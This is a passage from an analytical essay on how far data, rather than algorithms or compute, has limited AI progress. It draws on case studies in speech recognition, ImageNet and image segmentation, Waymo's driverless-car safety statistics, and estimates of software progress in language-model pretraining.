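Once Whisper existed, it could transcribe training audio for later models. According to *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used the second version of Whisper to transcribe audio for training the third. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) also made training data this way for *Granary*, running Whisper on about 1.06 million hours of speech in 25 European languages and keeping 643,000 hours.

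The filters were designed to catch Whisper's failures. Whisper sometimes invents text during silence or noise, so one program removed clips with repeated phrases, improbably long words or stock sentences such as "Thank you very much". Another removed clips with too many or too few characters for their length, and a third removed clips in the wrong language. A model trained on 14,000 hours of the filtered English data had an average error of 12.6%, compared with 12.7% for one trained on 23,500 hours that had gone through looser filters.

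| System or dataset | Speech with transcripts | Source of the transcripts | Speech without transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 (English) | 11,940 hours | Mostly people typing or reading aloud | None |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 10 minutes | People | 53,000 hours |
| Whisper | 680,000 hours | The web, unchecked | None |
| Granary | 643,000 hours after filtering | Whisper | 1.06 million hours before filtering |

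Hours of training data are hard to compare because later systems build on the data used for earlier ones. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026) reports a recogniser for Singapore's languages that was trained on 783 hours and nearly matched one trained on 120,000, with an error rate of 14.9% against 14.3%. But it started from a model that could already recognise speech. Granary's transcripts likewise depend on the human transcripts used to train Whisper.

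A speech recognizer's accuracy also limits how useful its transcripts are as training data. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, trained models on 190,000 hours of YouTube speech with a mixture of human and automatic captions. Those models had error rates up to 2.7 percentage points higher than models trained on the team's own filtered collection.

### Changing only the data

OpenAI did not release Whisper's training data, so Ngo and colleagues collected 3 million hours of English web audio with transcripts to replace it, then filtered this down to about 1 million hours. Because they kept Whisper's architecture and changed only the data, their experiments show how much the filtering helped. The table gives the average error of a model with 39 million parameters on 14 test sets of short recordings.

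| Filter | Hours kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| English audio and text only | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Also drop transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| Instead drop transcripts with repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| Drop repeated lines and capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| Drop repeated lines, capitals and lower case | 0.94 million | 22.6% |
| Drop transcripts that disagree with a machine's version | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

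The case filter drops a transcript if most of its lines are all in capitals or all in lower case, as in the output of many older recognisers. The repeat filter checks whether any line is identical to the one before it. Repeated captions can push the text out of step with the audio, so the model learns to match sounds with the wrong words. The comparison filter transcribes the audio with a speech recogniser and measures the word error rate between the result and the posted transcript. It drops a whole transcript if the rate is above 50%, and an individual segment if it is above 70%. The recogniser's transcript may contain mistakes, but it is accurate enough to show when a posted transcript belongs to another video.

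Removing repeated lines lowered the error by 14.5 points. For a slightly larger model, increasing the filtered speech 20-fold, from 50,000 to 1 million hours, lowered the error by only 2.1 points. A larger model might have gained more from the extra data, but the bad transcripts clearly raised the small model's error. Filtering was more valuable here than in the translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues, where it mainly saved compute.

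The researchers found the signs of bad transcripts by reading examples, then refined their judgement by trial and error. Like Whisper's developers, they had regarded all-lowercase text as a sign of machine output, but they left out the lowercase rule because adding it to the other two raised the error slightly. They also chose the 50% and 70% thresholds by experiment.

A program could probably have found most of this by itself. Repeated lines and capital letters are easy to count, and removing repeats had a large enough effect to show up in one test on a small model. A language model could also read thousands of transcripts and propose what to count, though testing each proposal would take a training run. The scores would still depend on the 14 test sets and their human transcripts, which people only have to make once.

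Some judgements are harder to automate because people are unsure of them too. For *Whilter*, Ravenscroft, Close and colleagues (2025) had two experienced annotators label about 64 hours of web speech, then trained a filter on most of it. The filter missed 9% of the clips with several speakers, but 63% of the clips with synthetic speech. Synthetic speech was rare in the data, and the annotators could not always recognise it.

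### Languages with few recordings

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Meta trained it on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, then on transcribed speech. The largest model's character error rate, which counts errors in letters instead of words, averaged 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 18.0% for those with less than 10 hours. Only 36% of the languages with less than 10 hours had an error rate below 10%, compared with 95% of languages with more transcribed speech. Training on untranscribed speech did not make up for the shortage of transcripts.

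Meta therefore paid people to talk, aiming for ten hours from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages. It ended up with 3,350 hours in 348 languages. In some languages, contractors could not find enough speakers in time. Some speakers had no device that supported their script, or were less comfortable writing their language than speaking it. In such cases, a typist might write the transcript, or someone would later digitise handwritten notes. Roosters crowing in the background could make a recording unusable. Meta had a different contractor check samples in 206 languages, and 20 turned out to have the wrong language code.

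Better methods reduced the amount of data needed. Keren and colleagues trained a version of the model to use a few transcribed examples in a language when transcribing a new recording. On 32 languages left out of training, its character error rate with ten examples was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model given no examples. About one character in seven was still wrong, but ten transcribed sentences are much easier to get than ten hours of transcribed speech.

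Sometimes people have already made the transcripts. Asonitis and colleagues gathered 65,000 hours of speech in 76 languages, mostly from parliaments and broadcasters that publish recordings along with the text. A speech recogniser made a rough transcript of each clip, and a program searched the official text for the matching passage. In languages such as Burmese and Lao, the rough transcripts were often too poor to match anything. The researchers fine-tuned the recogniser on the clips that had matched and ran the search again. This recovered between 20% and 201% more speech, depending on the language, without any new recordings.

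However, parliamentary speeches do not sound like ordinary conversation. For *Monsoon*, Banga, Dhir and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that collects speech, paid people to talk by phone in pairs, usually with a stranger. A language model suggested the topics, and software drafted the transcripts. People then corrected the drafts in five rounds, with a second person checking each correction. The study analyses about 3,500 hours in each of seven languages of India. For six of them, the team compared a Whisper model trained on these conversations with one of the same size trained on about 10,700 hours of public data, much of it read aloud. The two were about equally accurate on the public data's test sets, but on independently collected conversations, the error rate of the model trained on Monsoon was 20 to 44 percentage points lower.

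Careful checking and selection also reduced errors. In Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, 1,000 hours of Monsoon data gave 10% to 39% fewer errors than 1,000 hours of similar conversations that people had transcribed only once. But the Monsoon data took more work per hour, because the company selected each final collection from about ten times as much checked speech. Increasing the data from 1,000 to about 3,500 hours cut errors by a further 11% to 14% on conversations and 21% to 25% on the older test sets, and errors were still falling in every case.

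### Labels, audio or ideas

In 2015, Baidu was short of transcripts, but plenty of audio already existed, including audiobooks that volunteers had been recording for years. Researchers lacked ideas for using untranscribed speech. A million automated researchers might have found self-supervised learning much sooner. They might also have tried unchecked web transcripts, as Whisper's developers later did with a standard architecture. However, Whisper used 57 times as much speech as Deep Speech 2's English model, so the automated researchers would have needed far more compute to use either idea.

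English transcripts are now plentiful overall but still lacking for some conditions. According to Ngo and colleagues, the third version of Whisper gets 2% of words wrong in clear audiobooks and 34% in meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Automated researchers could simulate some of the echo and noise, as Baidu did by adding background sounds to its training clips, but they would need recordings of real meetings to check that the simulation worked.

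For many smaller languages, speakers and transcripts are scarce. Monsoon's Kashmiri collection contains 3,330 hours from 2,936 people, slightly more than an hour each. With enough money, a laboratory could record that many people at once, so the length of the conversations need not delay it. But it would first have to find the speakers and people who can write Kashmiri well enough to correct the transcripts.

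## Image recognition and self-driving cars

Image recognition means naming or outlining what a photograph shows. These labels are easier to get than transcripts of Kashmiri, because almost anyone can say whether a picture contains a cat. Developers of self-driving cars also need labelled pictures, but above all they need to know what happens when the car drives among other people. This evidence from the road has taken much longer to accumulate than labelled photographs, which became plentiful within a few years.

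### Labelling ImageNet

Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, dates the idea for ImageNet to 2006, when the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to collect photographs for every noun in English. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Slides by the ImageNet team show how much work this seemed to require. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three people checking every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the job would take

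(40,000 × 10,000 × 3)/2 = 600 million seconds,

or 19 years for one person who never stopped. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Shared equally among them, 600 million seconds comes to less than three and a half hours each.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's pictures were collected and labelled. A program searched the web for each category's names, including their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers then read a definition of the category and marked the pictures that fitted it. Because workers made mistakes and sometimes disagreed, several voted on each picture. Pictures of cats needed few votes, but pictures of Burmese cats might need five. To set the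 number for each category, the team had at least ten people vote on a sample of its pictures, then calculated how reliable each pattern of votes was. In a later check, 99.7% of the pictures were in the right category.

ImageNet's first release had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories (Deng 2009). By August 2014 it had 14.2 million in 21,841 categories. A million automated researchers could have designed the searches and the voting rules in an afternoon, but they would still have needed workers to label the pictures. Those workers were easy to find, and adding more of them sped up the job.

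### What AlexNet needed

From 2010, the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the dataset's categories. A program got five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012, a neural network now called AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards for five to six days.

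AlexNet used a much older design, the convolutional network. Such a network checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns, so it has fewer connections to learn than a general network of similar size. Yann LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that AlexNet closely resembles LeCun's LeNet, and attributes the long delay between them partly to a lack of efficient computing tools.

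Just before 2012, researchers still lacked one ingredient or another. Entrants in the first two ImageNet contests had the pictures, but Hsu reports that the best systems improved only marginally. In 2011, a Swiss laboratory won four contests with a convolutional network trained on graphics chips, but the datasets were smaller, and most vision researchers kept using their existing methods. Krizhevsky had already written fast code to train such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. He extended it to ImageNet and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom.

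New ideas also helped the network learn more from the same data. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, enough to memorise much of its training set. To prevent this, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random crops and mirror images. This multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, although the copies were far from independent. They also used dropout, which switched off half the units in two layers at random during training. A simpler formula for each unit's output made a small test network learn six times faster. Automated researchers might have found all of these techniques early, but in 2005 they would have lacked both the pictures and graphics chips that were easy to program for the purpose. Nvidia released its CUDA programming system only in 2007.

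### Do datasets set the date of an advance?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that a lack of high-quality datasets might have held AI back more than a lack of algorithms. For each of six famous advances, he counted the years since the main algorithm was published and since the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
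|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation system, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet at image recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

If the pattern is causal, a laboratory with a million automated researchers should spend its money on data, because the algorithms it needs are probably already in the literature. But the averages depend on choices that Wissner-Gross made with hindsight. He dated each algorithm by an early ancestor and each dataset by the version the winning team used. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm to about 1989 because it was a convolutional network, but it was also a new design that built on the success of AlexNet two years earlier. If he had dated the algorithm from AlexNet, it would have been newer than the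 dataset.

Better designs and more computing cut the winning error in the ImageNet contest from 15.3% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014, using the same training pictures. On the learning curve that Hestness and colleagues later measured for top-five image classification, cutting the error that much with data alone would take about five times as many pictures.

A short delay between a dataset and a breakthrough can also mean that a team collected the data because it was ready to use it. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its breakthrough, so the timing gives little evidence about whether a lack of text had been the obstacle. The Atari "dataset" consisted of more than fifty games, and the program generated its own experience by playing them, so the amount of data depended mainly on compute. Deep Blue had a library of 700,000 grandmaster games, but it also had special chips that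 examined about 200 million positions a second.

Another problem is that Wissner-Gross started from successes. Testing whether new datasets cause breakthroughs would also require counting the datasets that no breakthrough followed. Russakovsky and colleagues mention TinyImages, which had 80 million pictures in 2008, far more than ImageNet, but nobody had checked the labels and many were wrong. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) find in *How Small is Big Enough?* that CIFAR-10 played a crucial part in the rise of deep learning despite being small. A dataset can matter because experimenting on it needs little computing power.

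The comparison also leaves out compute, apart from a remark that researchers had to optimise old algorithms for the hardware of the day. AlexNet came 23 years after LeCun's early network and three years after ImageNet, but only two years after Nvidia began selling the graphics cards that Krizhevsky used. By the same reasoning, graphics cards would have been the limiting factor.

Jack Morris made a newer version of the argument in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He matches each of four breakthroughs to a source of data: deep networks to ImageNet, large language models to the web, chatbots to human ratings, and reasoning models to programs that check answers. He argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that if nobody had invented AlexNet, some other design would probably have learned from ImageNet. As evidence, he cites researchers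 who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of language model until it performed about as well as a transformer, the standard design, on the same data.

This is a better argument than the one from dates, because it addresses what would have happened otherwise. It explains why swapping one good design for another often makes little difference. But three of Morris's four sources had been available for years before the breakthrough. The web was large by 2000, laboratories could always have paid people to rate text, and compilers, which can check whether a program is valid, date from the 1950s. These sources became useful once models were good enough to learn from them. Morris writes that transformers "unlocked" the web. A million automated researchers might have made these sources useful sooner, if they had the compute.

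### The same pictures with less compute

ImageNet stayed in use for so long that researchers could measure how much they gained from better methods alone. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) fixed both the dataset and the target, which was AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% with five guesses per image. They retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the target. In 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which meant that the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. By the usual estimate of Moore's law, chips improved about 11-fold over the same period.

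Part of the saving came from learning more from each picture. EfficientNet-b0, the best design, needed 22 times fewer passes through the dataset than AlexNet and half as much computing per pass. Each pass still covered the whole dataset, so this does not show that EfficientNet-b0 could have learned from 22 times fewer pictures. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including sparser connections, shortcuts between layers and batch normalisation. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those would lower the total saving in computing from 44-fold to 30-fold.

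The choice of target matters as well. An early design may need a moderate amount of extra compute to reach an easy target and an absurd amount to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. They therefore fitted one equation to the published results of 124 models instead of choosing a single target:

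accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* rises with the logarithm of compute and *D* with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Both also rise with the year, to represent better algorithms. Because the equation multiplies *C* by *D*, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

With AlexNet's compute and data in 2012, the fitted equation predicts an accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. Ten times as many pictures would raise this to 62%, and ten times the compute to 66%. Eight years of better algorithms, with the same pictures and compute, would raise it to 78%. The model is rough, but these predictions suggest that by 2012 the number of pictures was no longer the main limit on accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

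They also compared pairs of well-known models and divided the credit for the gains among the factors that changed. Each factor's share depends on the order in which you change them, so they averaged the shares over every possible order.

| Change of model | Algorithms | Compute | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
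| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Data accounts for more of the gains in the later comparisons because Google trained ViT-e on a far larger private collection. Even so, data's highest share in any pair the study compares is 28%. Here too, gains from cleaner data count as algorithmic progress.

The clearest evidence in favor of the million automated researchers may be a small experiment that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error by more than half by adding modern techniques, without using more data or compute. In principle, somebody could have found those techniques in 1989 by thinking and running small tests. But both efficiency studies measure how much new ideas helped once ImageNet existed, so they cannot show how far vision research would have got without it.

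### Changing only the filter

DataComp, a contest that Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses the usual arrangement by fixing the training code and compute and letting entrants change only the data. Entrants choose from a pool of up to 12.8 billion pictures from the web, each with its accompanying text. The organisers train CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, on each entrant's selection and test it on 38 tasks without further training. One task is ImageNet, where the model picks the category name that best fits each picture.

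For the larger pools, the best of the organisers' own filters kept only pairs whose captions fitted their pictures well, ranking in the top 30% as scored by an existing CLIP model, and whose pictures resembled those in ImageNet. This removed nearly nine pairs in ten. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. In each row, the number of examples the model saw in training, counting repeats, equals the size of the pool.

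| Pool | No filter | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million pairs | 17.6% | 29.7% |
| 1.28 billion pairs | 45.9% | 63.1% |
| 12.8 billion pairs | 72.3% | 79.2% |

Filtering helped at every size, but a tenfold larger pool with matching compute helped more. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained with the same compute, had scored 75.5%. The filter that produced 79.2% used OpenAI's CLIP to score the captions, so an existing model helped select the data for a better one. The ImageNet team had claimed in its slides that datasets made by machines could only match the best algorithms of the time. That may hold when a machine has to supply every label, but in DataComp people had written most of the captions, and the model only had to identify the bad ones.

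Choosing a filter is easy to automate because a program can compare filters without a human judge. Automated researchers would be tempted to try thousands of filters on a small pool and use the winner in a large training run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) shows that the winner can be the wrong choice for the large run. If a filter keeps 10% of 128 million image-text pairs, a model that trains on 128 million examples sees each pair ten times. With ten times the compute, it sees each pair a hundred times, and by then there is little left to learn from them. The best filters were therefore strict when compute was scarce and looser when it was plentiful. Goyal and colleagues measured how quickly data of different quality lost its value with repetition, and used this to predict good mixtures for longer runs. Thinking can reduce the compute needed to test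 filters, but only after somebody has made those measurements.

### Models take over the outlining

Researchers had begun to share labelling work between people and models by 2015. *LSUN* (2015) describes a dataset for which Mechanical Turk workers answered questions such as whether a picture showed a kitchen. Their answers were used to train networks that labelled the easy pictures and left the ambiguous ones to people. Drawing the exact outline of an object takes much longer than saying what it is. Meta went much further in sharing the work between people and models with Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues described its three-stage "data engine" in 2023.

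At first, professional annotators clicked on objects, an early version of the model proposed outlines, and the annotators corrected them. Meta retrained the model six times on the results. The time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14, and this stage produced 4.3 million outlines. Next, the model filled in the objects it was confident about, and people outlined the ones it had missed. The time per outline went back up to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder, but the average number of outlines per picture rose from 44 to 72. This stage added 5.9 million outlines. Finally, the model worked alone. A program prompted it with a grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million pictures, kept the stable outlines that the model was confident about, and removed duplicates, which left 1.1 billion outlines.

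Meta checked the automatic outlines by asking annotators to correct every one in 500 pictures. For 94% of the outlines, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90%. A model trained only on the automatic outlines was almost as good as one trained on all the outlines. Drawing 1.1 billion outlines at 14 seconds each would have taken one person nearly 500 years of continuous work.

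SAM 2 extended the method to video in 2024. With the original model's help, annotators took about 38 seconds to outline an object in one frame. By the last stage they took 4.5 seconds, because the new model carried the outline from frame to frame and they only had to fix its mistakes. SAM 3, from November 2025, finds every example of a phrase such as "striped cat", so annotation also involves checking that each object fits the phrase and that none is missing. Meta first had people make these checks, then trained language models on their decisions. The models took over most of the checking, which made the process about twice as fast and let people concentrate on the pictures where the system failed. The resulting collection covers 4 million phrases and 52 million outlines, and a further collection that people did not check contains 1.4 billion outlines.

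Human effort per label fell steeply here because the answer is visible in the picture. A model that has seen enough outlines can find the edge of a cup it hasn't seen before, and a person can tell at a glance whether the edge is right. A label for whether a shadow on a scan turned out to be cancer would be different, because the picture may not contain the answer and someone has to wait for the biopsy.

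### Rare events on the road

Models can increasingly outline the pedestrians in a driving video themselves, but developers have to find out on the road what pedestrians will do next and how they will react to a car with nobody in it. Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025), in *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, count driving among the fields where more data helps, since sensor logs capture many of the situations a car will meet. They add that a "long tail" of rare events, such as extreme weather and erratic behaviour, calls for richer data.

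Suppose a dangerous situation comes up on average once in 10 million miles. If such events are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*n*/10,000,000). A test fleet would have about a 10% chance of encountering the situation in 1 million miles, and would need to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance. A million automated researchers could write long lists of strange things that might happen, but they could not tell from the lists what was missing, how often each event happens, or what data a laser sensor would record as a wet mattress slid off a lorry.

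The same formula tells us how far a car must drive to prove that it is safe. If a system causes deaths at a rate of *F* per mile, the chance of *n* miles without a death is e^(−*Fn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, we need this chance to be no more than 5%, so

*n* = ln(20)/*F* ≈ 3/*F*.

There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company's cars would need to drive 3/0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the slightly lower death rate of the time and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

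Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. To estimate a car's death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8 billion miles. When the software changes, the miles the old version drove are only indirect evidence about the new one. Automated researchers could produce a better version every day, and each would start with no miles driven.

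Companies can get evidence sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, compared its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver to human driving in the same cities. Its cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence about injuries, but applying it to deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths.

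### Waymo's miles, models and simulations

In January 2023, Waymo completed its first million miles with paying or invited passengers and nobody at the wheel. It passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, reached 127 million by the end of September, and was close to 200 million in February 2026. Between the end of September and February, it added nearly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 250 million miles would take a little over a year.

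In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models on up to 500,000 hours of driving to predict how the car and the traffic around it would move. As in language modelling, the error fell along a power law as compute grew. The best use of extra compute was to increase model size about 1.5 times as fast as dataset size on a logarithmic scale, so ten times as much driving data would call for a model about 32 times as large. Models that predicted better also drove better in simulation. The team also tried training on the recorded movements of other vehicles, which would make each mile more useful because one Waymo car passes many human drivers.

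Waymo uses simulation to expose its software to events its cars have rarely or never met. The company says the software drives billions of simulated miles. In February 2026 it presented the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The system can turn a written description of a tornado or an elephant in the road into matching camera and laser data. Developers can also repeat one near miss with a thousand variations, so thinking can replace a good deal of driving. But if simulated drivers brake for others more readily than real drivers do, the car will learn to expect it. Waymo has to compare simulated traffic with real traffic to find such errors, and it has the least real data for the rarest events.

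### Why driverless cars took so long

The Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that sceptics also use against forecasts of an intelligence explosion. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of trying, observing and adjusting, but this has taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit the speed of each round.

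The contrast is real, since the rules of chess give a program a perfect simulator. But the decades spent developing self-driving cars combine several delays, and faster thinking would affect them differently. One delay is the time needed to learn to drive. According to the same article, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's 500,000 hours are 25,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, but it suggests that much better learning methods are possible. If automated researchers found them, this delay could shrink greatly. Some lessons would still require driving on real roads. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The rule about school buses was well known, and engineers could have tested for it as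 often as they liked, but the fault was found only after the cars encountered real buses.

A company could build a perfectly safe self-driving car and still need years of driving to prove it, however quickly its researchers think. A teenager can get a licence by passing a short test rather than driving 250 million miles, because insurers and governments have a century of records on how people drive, and because one bad driver endangers only the people around one car. A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car at once. Testing more cars would shorten the wait, but putting them on the road before the system is proven safe exposes more people to the risk.

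Regulators and investors can also stop a company whose technology is still improving. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The regulator also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo, by contrast, raised $16 billion in February 2026. It needs the money for cars, sensors, charging depots and staff in every new city, and better ideas about steering don't make any of these much cheaper.

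## Pretraining of language models

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Post-training then teaches it particular skills and behaviour. Most of the text used in pretraining existed before anyone thought of training on it, whereas Waymo has to drive to collect its data.

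*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are usually scored. A program gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". If that was 40%, the loss on the word is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. The average loss over a long text is the model's cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions.

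A laboratory can choose text, train a model on it and score the result entirely on its own computers, so a million automated researchers seem likely to do well at pretraining. How well they would do depends on where past gains came from.

### Measuring software progress

Better methods and better data let a laboratory get more out of the same chips. Researchers express this as

effective compute = *M* × *C*,

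where *C* is the training compute and *M* is the compute multiplier relative to some older method. They can estimate *C* from the chips and the training time, but they have to infer *M* from whatever improvement in test scores the growth of *C* leaves unexplained, which is why it mixes algorithms with data.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes two ways to estimate the rate of software progress. The first measures how fast the compute needed for a given test score fell. Often only a few models reached that score, so the estimate is unreliable and can be as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. The second fits an equation relating scores to compute and date, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the equation chosen. Ho's own version falsely assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill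 has argued that correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

The published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gives a lower figure of twofold to fivefold a year. The two models took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

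If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho doubts that the differences in their designs could account for so large a gain. DeepSeek-V3 handles attention and word order differently, and it is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token.

Ho regards Beren Millidge's argument as the best case for crediting the data. Millidge, who compared Qwen3 with Llama 2, finds few truly algorithmic improvements in recent years that had a large effect. The main ones are mid-training (an extra training stage on more selective text) and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and both depend on having the right datasets. Millidge also expects that a GPT-4-sized model would have been substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark if it had been trained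 on GPT-3's dataset, enlarged to the size of GPT-4's but not improved. No laboratory would release such a model, so the contribution of data is easy to mistake for that of scale.

If data counts as better because it resembles the tests, some measured software progress is test preparation. Millidge compares the newer models to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 probably still contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Ho thinks test preparation inflates the estimates of progress only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, but can't quantify the effect.

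### Crossing recipes with datasets

In 2026, Patel and Han ran a fuller version of the ablation that Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained each of the 49 combinations once, using 3.16 × 10^18 operations. To see how scores changed with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, with at least three runs for each point.

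Every run used the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. At each compute budget, the researchers searched for the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
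|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Newer model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

The ranges are one standard deviation either way. The researchers think the real uncertainty about the recipes is larger, because the results are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which they could tune only roughly.

If the two gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured gain was only a third of that, although the two hardly seemed to interfere with each other. Across the 49 combinations of dataset and recipe, adding a fixed number of points for each dataset and another for each recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

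These results are compatible because points on a test do not convert into compute at a constant rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model loses 4 points when its compute is cut tenfold, and another 8 when it is cut tenfold again. A new dataset worth 4 points makes up for a tenfold cut, and a new recipe worth 2 points makes up for roughly a threefold cut. If together they are worth exactly 6 points, the first 4 make up for the first tenfold cut, but the other 2 are only a quarter of the 8 points lost in the second, so they make up for a further cut by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Together, the dataset and recipe are equivalent to about 18 times the compute, rather than the 32 times found by multiplying their separate effects.

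The real shortfall is steeper than in this example, so the shape of the curve may not be the only cause. The 88% comes from one run per combination at a single budget, while the multipliers depend on the curves across several budgets.

The overlap also makes it misleading to say that data contributed 12 of the 15. If both separate figures are treated as gains over the 2019 pair, the split depends on which change is counted first. Counting the new data first gives it a factor of 12 and the recipes the remaining 15/12, or 1.25. Counting the recipes first gives them 3.7 and the data about 4.1. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for vision models, attributes about 72% of the gain to data. Data's share is larger in either order, though only slightly if the recipes are counted first.

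### What small models can't show

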